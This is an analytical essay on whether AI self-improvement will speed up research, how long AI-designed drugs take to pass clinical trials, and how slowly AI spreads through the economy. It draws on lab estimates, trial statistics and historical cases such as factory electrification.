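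The share of tasks AI can do and the amount of AI labour the computers can run each set a ceiling on total research. Let 1 be the research that the human staff can do without AI. Suppose AI supplies a hundred times as much labour as the staff but can do only half of the tasks. The staff have to do the rest, so with Tadepalli's main value for the elasticity of substitution, 0.61, total research cannot exceed 5.9. Now suppose AI can do 99 percent of the tasks, but the computers can run only as much AI labour as the staff supply. Total research then cannot exceed 2, because the same computers have to cover many more tasks. For progress to keep accelerating on a fixed stock of computers, improvements in capability have to raise the first ceiling fast enough, and improvements in efficiency have to raise the second.

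Tadepalli estimates a separate *r* for each. The estimate for capability is 3.45, well above one. It is based on a test by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Since 2023, the length of the tasks that AI can complete with a 50 percent success rate in this test has doubled every 131 days. Tadepalli infers that each doubling lets AI take over about 60 percent of the remaining human work. This inference depends on two big assumptions, that the tasks in METR's test have the same mix of lengths as those in real AI research and that length is what makes a task hard.

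For efficiency, *r* is only 1.07. When Tadepalli drew 200,000 combinations of plausible inputs, both values exceeded one in 49 percent of them, and the efficiency value was the lower one in 80 percent. The paper rightly warns against reading the 49 percent as a probability, because estimates of efficiency gains differ by a factor of ten or more.

Much of that disagreement is about computing power. One study that Tadepalli draws on accounts for a 6,930-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023. All but a factor of about 2.6 came from changes whose benefit depends on the scale of training. If only the factor of 2.6 counted, *r* would be about 0.1, and self-improvement on a fixed stock of computers would stall almost at once. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a reason it might not stall. Developers may have found methods that suit large computers because they kept getting larger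 ones, and with a fixed stock they might look for different methods.

Tadepalli's model also leaves out the computing power that AI researchers need for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90 percent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went on experiments and other work that did not directly produce a released model. If good ideas still need that much testing, a thousand times as many AI researchers would spend most of their time waiting for chips. The one attempt to measure how far extra researchers can make up for scarce computing power was inconclusive. Better AI earns money that buys more chips, but those chips need data centres, and local opposition helped to stop at least 20 data-centre projects in America in the first three months of 2026.

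Cunningham and colleagues also estimated that AI progress sustains itself if each extra point of capability makes AI research at least 15 percent more productive. They measure capability with an index by the research group Epoch AI, on which Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7. Claude gained 16 points between February 2025 and Opus 4.8, and Anthropic's engineers reported that an AI model had made them about four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think that figure is too high, but even if it were right, each point would have made the engineers only 9 percent more productive.

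The 9 percent is an average, though, and the effect has been growing. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last eight points, each would have added 19 percent, which is above the threshold. So the result is decent evidence that progress was not sustaining itself over that period as a whole, but weak evidence about the next two years.

### How much AI research AI does

Anthropic estimated that Claude led about 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. "Led" means Claude did most of a task from a general instruction while people supervised. Claude was at least a collaborator in more than 90 percent of the work and did none of it entirely on its own, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026).

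To get these figures, Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, internal messages and other documents, and sorted them into 378 narrow categories. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated the level of automation, so Anthropic is relying on its own product to grade itself. The index also weights tasks by the staff time they take, so a job that AI takes over completely could end up with almost no weight. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, the company said it planned to let outside evaluators monitor such figures. Until they do, the steep rise since February is more informative than the exact percentage.

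OpenAI announced in September that it had built an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028. Its agents still perform unevenly, however. After OpenAI published *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) in November, Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents completed 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, but failed 75 percent of complex coding tasks for running AI models.

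Choosing what to do next may be harder to automate than doing it. Anthropic compared Claude's choice of next step with the researcher's at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude's choices held up 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Human supervision is also becoming a bottleneck. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August AI agents worked six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even for non-technical staff, reading everything their agents wrote would take half the working week.

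Research has so far sped up much less than this activity has grown. Anthropic said in an August risk report that AI had made its AI research significantly faster, but probably not yet twice as fast (Benzinga, 2026). The company had become less sure of this because its tests were getting too easy for the models. In *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI also expected overall progress to lag behind the growth in code and experiments.

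Estimates of the lag differ widely. Anthropic has estimated that overall progress would double if researchers' productivity rose roughly 40-fold, about ten times the gain it had observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimates that a fivefold gain would be enough. If Redwood is right, a doubling could be close.

Test scores might show an acceleration more directly, but its estimated size depends on which model marks its start. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* recounts Anthropic's figures, which show capability growth speeding up 1.86-fold if the change began with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.28-fold if it began with the next version, Opus 4.6. Much of the estimated speedup depends on a single strong model, Claude Mythos Preview, and one large jump could have causes other than self-improvement.

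### What faster AI progress would change outside AI

Even if self-improvement takes off, a better model does not by itself shorten a clinical trial, make concrete set sooner, or get a law through parliament. If a ten-year project includes three years of unavoidable waiting, AI that did the other seven years of work a million times faster, rather than a hundred times faster, would finish the project less than a month sooner.

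Self-improvement could more reliably make powerful AI arrive sooner. If powerful AI arrived in 2028 instead of 2031, everything that depends on it could begin three years earlier. For a forecast with a fixed deadline, such as Amodei's in the roadshow, those three years might matter more than any later gain in intelligence.

The optimists' best reply, from Amodei, is that better AI would need fewer experiments and find substitutes for some of the slow ones. This is a reasonable hope, and nobody can rule it out from what today's models do. But it is too easy to answer every obstacle by saying that a cleverer AI would get around it. Genewein and colleagues, who take superintelligence seriously, stress that it would not be omnipotent and might not be able to cure ageing.

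Cunningham and colleagues point out that self-improvement needs only the skills that are useful for AI research, many of which have answers that a computer can check quickly. AI could therefore improve quickly at these skills and at mathematics, but slowly at work where data are scarce and feedback takes months. The events of 2026 fit that pattern: hundreds of open mathematical problems were solved, while a possible gene-editing system is still waiting for laboratory tests. This isn't proof, because biologists have had little time to use the newest models.

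A laboratory could get better evidence by giving successive AI models comparable biological problems and counting the rounds of experiments and the days each needed to reach a result that other laboratories could repeat. If every new generation needed clearly fewer rounds, the optimists would have good grounds for expecting the time spent waiting for experiments to shrink. The sceptics would have good grounds for doubting this if the number of rounds stayed the same while the models' scores in AI research kept rising.

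Data centre construction offers an earlier test, because AI companies badly want new data centres and have the best models to help them plan, design and get permits. If self-improvement removes bottlenecks in the physical world, the time from choosing a site to switching on the computers should fall sharply as the models improve. If that time doesn't fall sharply, a forecaster should not assume that AI will do more to speed up the construction of laboratories and hospitals, whose builders have less money and older models.

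## How to time the step from discovery to treatment

A discovery helps people only after someone has turned it into a product and shown that the product works. In medicine, the subject of AI companies' boldest promises, this usually takes more than a decade. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Amodei speculated that clinical trials, which now take about nine years, might take one year once AI designs better drugs. The geneticist Ruxandra Teslo wrote a reply, and most of the disagreement about timing is over whether she or Amodei is right about what makes trials slow.

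### From target to approval

Most drugs are small molecules that attach to a protein in the body or in a virus and change what it does. The protein is the drug's *target*. *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026) traces the path from target to approval using the example of saquinavir, an early HIV drug. Biologists first found that HIV with a broken version of a certain enzyme could not infect anything, which showed that the virus needs the enzyme to multiply. Others worked out the enzyme's shape, and chemists designed molecules to fit into it and block it. Companies then test such a molecule in animals to learn how the body absorbs it and whether it damages organs or DNA. In the United States, they need permission from the drug regulator, the FDA, before giving it to people.

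Trials in people have three phases. In Phase I, doctors give the drug to a small group, mainly to check that it is safe. Phase II is the first real test of whether the drug helps patients. Phase III compares it with a placebo or an existing treatment in hundreds or thousands of patients. The regulator then reviews the results.

The table gives typical figures. Those for the trials and the review come from a 2021 analysis of the years 2011 to 2020 by the Biotechnology Innovation Organization, an American trade group. Those for the work before trials come from Vas Narasimhan, who runs the Swiss drug company Novartis and sits on Anthropic's board, as reported in *诺华CEO质疑AI业界的治癌预期 称对缩短新药研发周期过于乐观* (赵, 2026).

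| Stage | Typical length | Share of drugs that pass | What AI shortens now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target, molecule and animal tests | 4 years | varies widely | up to 2 years |
| Phase I | 2.3 years | 52% | paperwork, search for patients |
| Phase II | 3.6 years | 29% | paperwork, search for patients |
| Phase III | 3.3 years | 58% | paperwork, search for patients |
| Regulator's review | 1.3 years | 91% | writing the application |

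These stages add up to 14.5 years. Narasimhan's own average for the whole process is 12, and Hill and Stein give 10 to 15. The pass rates multiply to 7.9 percent, so about one in thirteen drugs that enter trials reaches the market. The success rate is lower for cancer drugs. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites an estimate that they take 10.8 years to go through the three trial phases and have a less than 5 percent chance of passing them all.

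AI has so far saved the most time at the beginning of drug development. Saving two years out of 14.5 makes the whole process only 1.16 times as fast. In the later stages, AI mostly helps with documents. According to Constantin, Anthropic's founders told investors that their company's work can cut the writing of trial reports "from months to minutes". But the patients in those trials still have to take the drug for just as long.

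### Why a very good drug needs a smaller trial

Amodei argues that trials are slow mainly because most drugs barely work. The average cancer drug extends life by a few months and has serious side effects, so researchers need huge trials to tell whether it does more good than harm. A drug that works really well could get through trials much faster. He allows roughly a year for such a drug from start to finish, and expects researchers to need "a few tries" to find it.

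The statistics support him on the number of patients. Suppose half of the people with a certain cancer die within two years. Researchers divide patients at random into two equal groups and give the drug to one of them. They commonly want a 90 percent chance of detecting a real benefit and at most a 5 percent chance of reporting a difference when there is none. The number of patients they need in each group is then roughly:

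*n* = 10.5 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

*p*₁ is the share who die without the drug, and *p*₂ is the share who die with it. The 10.5 comes from the two error rates. Because the formula squares the difference between the groups, detecting an effect half as large takes about four times as many patients.

| Bad outcome without the drug | Bad outcome with the drug | Patients needed in both groups together |
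|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45% | about 4,200 |
| 50% | 40% | about 1,030 |
| 50% | 25% | about 150 |
| 50% | 10% | 46 |
| 1% | 0.2% | about 3,900 |

A two-year trial of a drug that cuts deaths from 50 to 10 percent could detect the benefit with 46 patients, while a trial of a marginally effective drug needs thousands. Researchers can also shorten a trial by enrolling more patients. If each patient's risk of dying stays constant over the two years, about 16 percent of untreated patients die in the first six months, compared with fewer than 3 percent of treated patients. A trial with 190 patients could detect that difference after six months.

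The argument is weaker for the drug in the last row. It also prevents four out of five bad outcomes, but the outcome is so rare that the trial still needs thousands of people. Small trials also provide little evidence about safety. If 23 people take a drug and none of them has a serious side effect, the true rate of that side effect could still be as high as 12 percent. Someone with a deadly cancer may accept that risk, but a healthy person who wants to prevent one probably should not.

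Imatinib, a Novartis drug for a form of leukaemia, offers a practical test of Amodei's argument. It worked so well in early patients that the FDA approved it in May 2001, less than three years after the first patient took it and before a large randomised trial had reported. That was much faster than usual, but still nearly three times as long as the year Amodei hopes for.

In *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, Teslo objects that Amodei confuses a trial's chance of success with its speed. Her example is osteoporosis, a disease that weakens bones. Rats without ovaries lose bone much as women do after menopause, and tests on them predict which drugs will work so reliably that 84 percent of Phase III trials succeed. Yet those trials typically need 10,000 to 16,000 participants for three to five years, because fractures are rare even among people at high risk. A trial can cost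 up to $1 billion, and only two new drugs remain in late development.

Osteoporosis shows that researchers can be nearly sure a drug will work and still need a long trial to prove it. It is weaker evidence against Amodei's point about effect size, since a drug that prevented nearly all fractures would need far fewer participants. But planners must choose a trial's size before they know how well the drug works. They can plan to stop early if the results are overwhelming, but that helps only when results come in quickly.

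### COVID-19 vaccines and Alzheimer's disease

Amodei's own example is the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19. Moderna gave its vaccine to the first volunteer on 16 March 2020, about nine weeks after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome. The FDA authorised it for emergency use on 18 December, nine months later. Moderna designed the vaccine in days, so even an instant design would have saved less than a week. Nearly all of the time went on making and testing it.

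The vaccines were extremely effective, but their trials were large. About 43,000 people took part in Pfizer and BioNTech's main trial. In the results that led to the vaccine's authorisation, 162 people in the placebo group had fallen ill with COVID-19, compared with 8 in the vaccine group, so the vaccine prevented about 95 percent of cases. Fewer than 1 percent of the placebo group had fallen ill, so this trial resembles the last row of the table rather than the row with 46 patients. The trial was fast because tens of thousands of people volunteered within months and the virus was spreading quickly. Companies also overlapped the trial phases, and governments paid for factories to make doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked.

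Amodei thinks the COVID vaccines should arguably have been approved in about two months. Moderna's two doses were four weeks apart, and immunity takes about two more weeks to build up, so this would have left less than three weeks to count infections. To decide that fast, researchers would have had to infect volunteers deliberately, or the FDA would have had to accept antibody levels as proof. Both were possible, but a better vaccine would not in itself have led to either.

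The length of an Alzheimer's trial depends heavily on whether the drug is meant to treat the disease or prevent it. Lecanemab, which the FDA fully approved in 2023, slowed patients' decline by 27 percent in an 18-month trial with 1,795 people. A drug that stopped the decline completely would have an effect 3.7 times as large, so its trial would need about a fourteenth as many patients, or roughly 130. A trial with more than that could also show the effect in less than 18 months. Amodei's argument works well for treatment, if such a drug can exist.

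Proving that a drug prevents Alzheimer's takes much longer, because the changes in the brain start some 15 to 20 years before the symptoms. In the A4 trial, researchers gave the drug solanezumab or a placebo to 1,169 older people who had signs of the disease in their brains but no symptoms. They followed the participants for about four and a half years, and the whole trial ran from 2014 to 2023, when it failed. If a drug has to be taken ten years before symptoms would begin, no trial can show within five years that it prevents them, even if the drug works perfectly. This matters for Amodei's forecast because he expects Alzheimer's to be prevented.

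Trials can save years by using a *surrogate endpoint*, a measurement such as a blood test or a scan that predicts how patients will do later. But the prediction may be wrong. In 2021 the FDA approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab because it removed a protein called amyloid from the brain, although the evidence that it helped patients was contradictory and the FDA's outside advisers had voted against it. The maker discontinued it in 2024. AI could help find better surrogates, but researchers would still have to show that they predict how patients do. Teslo describes a twelve-year effort to have bone density accepted as a surrogate in osteoporosis trials, which was slow partly because different companies held the data.

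Mental illness raises fewer problems of this kind. Trials of antidepressants usually last six to eight weeks, so researchers could quickly confirm that a cure for depression works, but finding one is difficult.

### What doctors and drug companies answered in November 2026

People who develop drugs or treat patients responded quickly to Amodei's roadshow promise. Lauterbach, who is a doctor, called it impossible. *Eli Lilly CEO becomes latest to push back* (Marcus, 2026) reports that the cardiologist Eric Topol agreed, though he described himself as "very optimistic" about what AI can do for health. Dave Ricks, who runs the drug company Eli Lilly, thought it would be amazing if the promise came true but that this was "not likely", because most of biology is still unknown and randomised trials in people are the slowest part of the work.

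These objections need separate answers. If Ricks is right about biology, AI will not be able to identify which drugs to make. Even if it can, those drugs may not reach patients by 2036 if he is right about trials.

Narasimhan gave the fullest version of the biological objection. He estimated that researchers understand about 5 percent of what happens in the human body, and said that AI learns programming and language much better because people understand those much better. The biotech founder Martin Borch Jensen said in Transformer's *Why AI won't cure cancer anytime soon* that AI will hit a bottleneck on questions that need data nobody can produce at scale, such as how organs interact in a living animal. Cancer is also more than 200 diseases with different causes, as the Harvard researcher Catherine Young points out in *We Need a Cure for AI Health Hype* (Huffington, 2026), so one cure will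 not be enough.

Optimists have decent answers to this, but they show only that AI might find the cures. They give no reason to expect cures within any particular number of years. Doctors used aspirin for more than seventy years before anyone knew how it worked, so a cure does not require complete understanding. Nobody can really measure what share of biology people understand, so the 5 percent is more an expression of doubt than a piece of data. AI could also invent tools to fill the gaps in understanding, as Amodei expects, and work on all 200 cancers at the same time.

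Huffington thinks AI cannot fix how people live, which by one estimate causes about 80 percent of chronic disease and early death. The new weight-loss drugs are a partial answer, because they change how people eat by reducing appetite.

The objection about trials is easier to check. Nicolas Kirchuk, who runs a cancer-drug company, wrote that a drug entering trials today will reach patients in the 2030s. He thought it realistic to turn advanced cancer into a chronic disease, as HIV now is for many people. Rod Wong, a doctor who expects AI to make development much faster, pointed out that developers are still not allowed to skip mouse experiments, manufacturing, talks with the FDA or trials.

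Narasimhan expects AI to cut the average time to develop a drug from 12 years to 8 over the next decade, and hopes the share of drugs entering trials that succeed will rise from 8 to 12 percent. He accepts that regulators might relax their demands if researchers could convince them that they can predict a drug's effects in people. Until then, he sees no way around testing a compound in animals and then in humans. He runs a company that profits from the present system, but he is also a director of Anthropic and has reason to speak well of AI, so his caution carries some weight.

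On the day Anthropic's shares were listed, Amodei said that progress against many diseases was "too slow" and that getting from a good idea to a treatment can take decades. His best answer on trials is still his argument about effect size, which depends on drugs being far better than nearly all the drugs that companies now test.

### What AI has done for drugs so far

The test case furthest along is rentosertib, a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and often kills within two to four years of diagnosis. The company Insilico Medicine used AI both to find the target and to design the molecule. *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug* (Proffitt, 2026) reports that the company identified the target at the end of 2019 and hopes for approval in September 2030, almost eleven years later.

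Insilico says its fastest projects have gone from nothing to a drug candidate in 9 to 18 months. "But after that, you're moving with the speed of traffic," its chief executive, Alex Zhavoronkov, told reporters. The Phase IIa trial treated each of its 71 patients for only 12 weeks but ran from April 2023 to August 2024, according to *Preliminary Phase 2a readout for a novel drug*. Respiratory Therapy reports that patients on the highest dose could breathe out 98 millilitres more air at the end than at the start, while patients on placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. This is encouraging, but each of the four groups had only about 18 patients.

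Insilico Medicine (2026) announced on 9 September that the first patient in its Phase III trial had received a dose. The trial will treat 320 people for 52 weeks at about 50 hospitals and clinics. The company expects the last patient to join in November 2028 and the first results in December 2029. Recruitment will therefore take about 26 months, more than twice as long as the treatment itself. At that rate, each site finds an average of one patient every four months. More sites or a better search for patients could shorten recruitment by a year or more without any change in the biology, and AI might well help with this.

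Few AI-designed drugs have got far enough to show whether they succeed more often than others. *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine* recounts an analysis of drugs from companies built around AI, which found that 21 of 24 had passed Phase I and 4 of 10 had passed Phase II. The Phase I result is far better than the usual 40 to 65 percent. The Phase II result, 40 percent, is close to the industry average, which BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise* puts at 29 percent and others put at about 40. With only ten drugs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12 to 74 percent, so any difference from the average means little.

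*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* offers a convincing explanation for the pattern. Phase I mostly tests the molecule, and AI is good at designing safe molecules that the body handles well. Phase II tests whether acting on the target helps patients, where AI does not yet seem to have much advantage. Even the Phase I result may overstate AI's advantage, because many of these companies chose well-known targets that were unlikely to cause safety problems, as the chemist Andreas Bender and others have argued. *AI in Drug Discovery* also lists two failures, a drug from the company Recursion that showed little benefit and a programme that its competitor Exscientia stopped.

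No AI-designed drug has finished Phase III. If the Phase I success rate of 87.5 percent held up and success rates in the later stages stayed as they are, about 13 percent of drugs entering trials would reach the market instead of 8 percent. If the Phase II rate of 40 percent also held up, 18 percent would. That would be very valuable to the industry, but more than four out of five drugs would still fail. The 12 percent Narasimhan hopes for looks reasonable by comparison.

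AlphaFold has had longer to show an effect. In July 2021 Google DeepMind published hundreds of thousands of protein shapes that its program had predicted, so biologists could look up shapes that had previously taken months or years to determine. Hill and Stein used this as a natural experiment, because AlphaFold added a lot for proteins whose shape was unknown but little for those whose shape was already known. If AlphaFold speeds up drug development, research on proteins with newly predicted shapes should have grown faster than research on the others.

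Between 2021 and 2024, basic research publications about the newly predicted proteins grew by 16 to 25 percent relative to those about the other proteins, and by 2024 the gap had reached 35 to 40 percent. But Hill and Stein found no such increase in published experiments that test whether possible drugs bind to the newly predicted proteins, which is one of the first steps in drug development. They suggest that knowing a protein's shape is not enough, because companies also want to know what it does and whether it matters in a disease. Biologists have to find that out in cells and animals.

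This is the best evidence so far of a bottleneck after an AI breakthrough, but it is not conclusive. The estimate for drug experiments has wide error margins, and drug companies leave much of this work unpublished. The increase in basic research may also lead to drugs later. More positively, Innovation Growth Lab (2025) found that papers linked to AlphaFold were twice as likely to be cited in clinical articles. But researchers who use AlphaFold may have chosen more medically promising topics anyway, so Hill and Stein's comparison of proteins is better evidence about cause and effect.

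### What new rules could speed up

Governments have begun to shorten some of the steps they control. In December 2022 the US Congress removed the legal requirement to test new drugs on animals, and in April 2025 the FDA published a plan to replace many animal tests of antibody drugs with computer models and human cells. Two months later the FDA announced vouchers for drugs of national priority, promising a decision in one to two months instead of ten to twelve. In February 2026 the FDA's leaders said that approval would normally require one large trial with supporting evidence instead of two trials. Companies often run the two trials at the same time, so dropping one saves more money than time.

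In April 2026, Britain brought in new trial rules that combine the scientific and ethical reviews in one application. Australia goes further for most early trials, requiring only an ethics committee's review and a notice to the regulator. Teslo reports, based on informal interviews with people in the industry, that trials there can start giving patients drugs about twice as fast as in the United States. She wants other countries to copy Australia's approach, partly because AI needs far more human data before it can predict how drugs will work in people.

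Skipping the usual series of trials would be a larger change. In February 2025, doctors in Philadelphia treated a baby with a gene-editing therapy that they and their colleagues had designed in about six months for his particular mutation. That November, FDA leaders proposed a way for such personalized treatments to be approved after a few patients had done well, if there was a good biological reason to expect that result. This approach suits rare diseases with one known genetic cause. It would be much harder to justify for heart disease, because many patients do well for years without a new drug.

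Faster approval can also change which drugs companies develop. Teslo cites a 2015 study estimating that each year saved in getting a cancer drug to market raises research spending by 7 to 23 percent. But a faster review saves at most about a year. To get below five years in total, researchers need shorter trials, which depend on large effects, outcomes that appear quickly, and fast recruitment.

### A calendar for one drug

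Suppose that in January 2027 an AI starts looking for a drug against one advanced, fairly common cancer, and that the drug it finds turns out to work.

In the fast case, the AI finds a molecule in nine months, and the animal tests and manufacturing take six more. Doctors combine Phases I and II in a single one-year trial. The drug cuts two-year deaths from 50 to 10 percent, so 190 patients and six months of follow-up are enough for Phase III. Recruitment takes six months, and the regulator decides within two months of receiving the application.

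In the slow case, AI saves two years before the trials, and the remaining stages take as long as they did on average between 2011 and 2020.

| Step | Fast case | Slow case |
|---|---|---|
| Search for a drug begins | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| First patient takes the drug | April 2028 | January 2029 |
| Phase II ends with a good result | April 2029 | November 2034 |
| Phase III begins | July 2029 | November 2034 |
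| Phase III ends | July 2030 | March 2038 |
| Regulator approves the drug | November 2030 | July 2039 |

The fast case takes just under four years and the slow case twelve and a half. If patients joined as slowly as Insilico expects for rentosertib, that alone would make the fast case about nine months longer.

For a drug to be on the market by the roadshow deadline of November 2036, the search for it could start as late as January 2033 in the fast case. In the slow case, the drug would already have to be in trials today, having entered Phase I by about May 2026.

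Most drugs fail, so the number of attempts that fit into the time also matters. If the drug in the fast case fails at the end of Phase II and the researchers use what they have learned to start again, the second drug wins approval in February 2033. If that one fails at the same stage, the third wins approval in May 2035. A fourth would come too late. There is therefore just enough time for Amodei's "few tries", if every step goes as fast as in the table. In the slow case, a failure in November 2034 would delay approval until 2047.

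## How to time the step from working product to wide use

A drug approved in 2030 doesn't help patients until doctors prescribe it. *Diffusion* is the spread of a working product through firms, public services and households. How long it takes depends largely on how much people have to change to use the product.

Drugs can spread quickly because doctors and pharmacies already know how to supply pills. The HIV drug saquinavir and two drugs of the same class reached the American market between December 1995 and March 1996, and the country's death rate from HIV fell by almost half between 1996 and 1997. Other drugs spread slowly. A large trial showed in 1981 that beta blockers, a cheap type of heart drug, save lives after a heart attack, but fifteen years later only about six in ten eligible patients in American health plans were getting them. An AI-designed cancer drug approved in November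 2030 could be in wide use by 2032 if it spread as fast as the HIV drugs, but if it spread as slowly as beta blockers, about four in ten eligible patients would still be going without it in 2045.

AI itself may spread more slowly than either, since hospitals, laboratories and offices might have to rebuild their work around it.

### Why diffusion may take decades

The best-known case for slow diffusion is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor wrote for the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They call AI "normal" because they expect it to change nearly everything over decades, as electricity and the internet did, even if its abilities keep improving quickly.

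*AI as Normal Technology* distinguishes invention, which produces better AI methods, from innovation, which turns these methods into products. Diffusion comes afterwards, as people start using the products and then organisations adapt to them. The table combines an example from the law journal Jotwell with the obstacles and measures in Narayanan's World Bank slides, which share the paper's title.

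| Stage | Example | What slows it down | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | A better language model | Researchers all pursue the same ideas | Benchmarks |
| Innovation | A legal research tool that uses the model | The model is capable but unreliable | Experiments on how much the tool helps |
| Early adoption | Some lawyers use the tool | Learning takes time, and mistakes are risky | Surveys |
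| Adaptation | Law firms reorganise around it | Organisations, laws and habits change slowly | Economic statistics |

Narayanan and Kapoor expect the longest delays where mistakes are costly. Suppose an AI saves $20 of staff time per case if nobody checks its work. If each extra mistake costs $2,000, the AI is worth using as long as it adds mistakes in fewer than 1 percent of cases. If a mistake costs $200,000, the limit is 0.01 percent. The user also needs evidence that the AI stays below the limit. By a common rule of thumb, 3/*L* cases in a row without a mistake are enough to be 95 percent sure that the error rate is below a limit *L*. That means 300 cases if a mistake costs $2,000 and 30,000 if it costs $200,000.

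A hospital that sees 3,000 such cases a year would need ten years to collect this evidence, but a hundred hospitals of that size would need about five weeks if they pooled their records. Hospitals need far more evidence than other users because their mistakes can do more harm, but this leads to decades of delay only if they test alone or have to start again with every new model.

Developers' own tests are no substitute for results in real use. *Lab vs. Life*, a sympathetic but critical discussion of the essay, quotes the essay's example of a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate when its maker, Epic, tested it, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms.

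Narayanan has since tried to measure the reliability problem. In a July 2026 conference talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, he reported that models released by three leading companies over about two years had become dramatically more accurate but only five or ten percentage points more reliable. If an AI agent with 70 percent accuracy succeeds at the same 70 percent of tasks every time, a company can hand those tasks over, but if it fails at random, somebody has to check everything. The benchmarks his team examined gave both kinds of agent the same score. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra came out months after the talk, so the gap between accuracy and reliability may have narrowed.

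Narayanan and Kapoor have also become more explicit about what could overturn their thesis. In a footnote to *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025), they conceded that the thesis might be wrong, and that this was more likely if AI achieved recursive self-improvement. In his 2026 talk, Narayanan defended it "unless and until there is some future discontinuity". He still doubted that self-improvement would be enough, because the main obstacles lie outside the laboratory. He agreed that today's AI could transform the economy, but thought this would take a couple of decades.

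In November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan announced a new research organisation in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. It will measure the pace of diffusion and look for ways to remove bottlenecks, for example by testing more drugs on computers. They still expect human and organisational change to set the pace, but if people can remove some of the bottlenecks, their work could help prove the forecast of "decades" wrong.

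### How factories took up electricity

Narayanan and Kapoor's main historical example is the American factory. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned a shaft under the ceiling, and belts ran from the shaft to every machine, so all the machines stopped when the engine did. Owners stacked the work on several floors to keep the shafts short and placed machines where the shafts could reach them, even if materials then had to travel back and forth.

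Thomas Edison opened a power station in Manhattan in 1882. At first, most factory owners who switched to electricity replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts, belts and buildings. This saved some fuel, but people worked much as before.

The large gains from electricity came when engineers gave each machine its own small motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work, on a single floor, in lighter buildings with better light and room for overhead cranes. One breakdown no longer stopped the whole factory. But this required new buildings, and engineers and managers who knew how to plan them. An owner whose steam-powered factory still ran well had little reason to scrap it, and electricity was expensive until large power stations brought the price down.

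According to *The Installation Trap*, electric motors supplied 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899, 53 percent in 1919 and 78 percent in 1929. Productivity growth hardly changed between 1899 and 1919. In the following decade, total factor productivity, which measures output relative to labour and capital together, rose by 5.3 percent a year. The gains arrived about forty years after Edison's power station opened.

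Forty years is a rough benchmark. It shrinks to twenty if the count starts in 1899, when motors were already in some use. The economic historian Paul David, who made the example famous in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), found that the spread of electric motors to individual machines could account for about half of the acceleration in productivity growth in the 1920s. Electricity alone might therefore have produced a smaller and less sudden jump.

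### Why productivity can fall before it rises

Firms that adopt a major new technology first have to retrain people, redesign jobs and collect data, which costs money long before it pays off. Official statisticians count the working time this takes, but mostly don't count the redesigned business as an investment. Measured productivity therefore falls at first and rises later, like the letter J. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson described this pattern in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021).

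Suppose a firm with 100 employees has ten of them redesign its work for two years while the other 90 carry on as usual. Measured output per employee falls by 10 percent, although the ten are building something valuable. In the third year all 100 return to ordinary work and produce 15 percent more than before the redesign. The statistics show a jump of 28 percent in one year, which exaggerates the gain because the earlier figures left out the value of the redesign. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues estimated that American productivity in 2017 was 15.9 percent higher than the official figures once they counted this kind of hidden investment for computers and software.

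Weak productivity figures could therefore mean that AI is of little use, or that firms are investing in it. The J-curve can be used to excuse any disappointing figure, but a firm in the dip of the curve should be able to show what it spends on retraining and redesign.

Most firms have probably not got that far. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of senior executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, conducted between November 2025 and January 2026. Eighty-nine percent said AI had neither lowered nor raised their firm's labour productivity over the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise it by 1.4 percent over the next three. Growth models are needed to estimate how such gains add up across an economy.

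### Why AI might spread faster

To use electricity, factory owners had to buy motors and often new buildings, while anyone with a phone can start using AI. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) argues that better comparisons are social media, search engines and smartphones, which came into wide use within years. By August 2024, less than two years after ChatGPT appeared, 40 percent of American adults had used generative AI, the kind that produces text and images. Personal computers had reached only 20 percent three years after their launch.

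Both arguments are about how quickly people sign up, which is weak evidence of how much they use AI or what for. In August 2024, Americans used generative AI for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of their working hours. Narayanan and Kapoor add that most American doctors use AI in some way, but often to transcribe notes. In 2024 only about 12 percent asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11 percent the year before.

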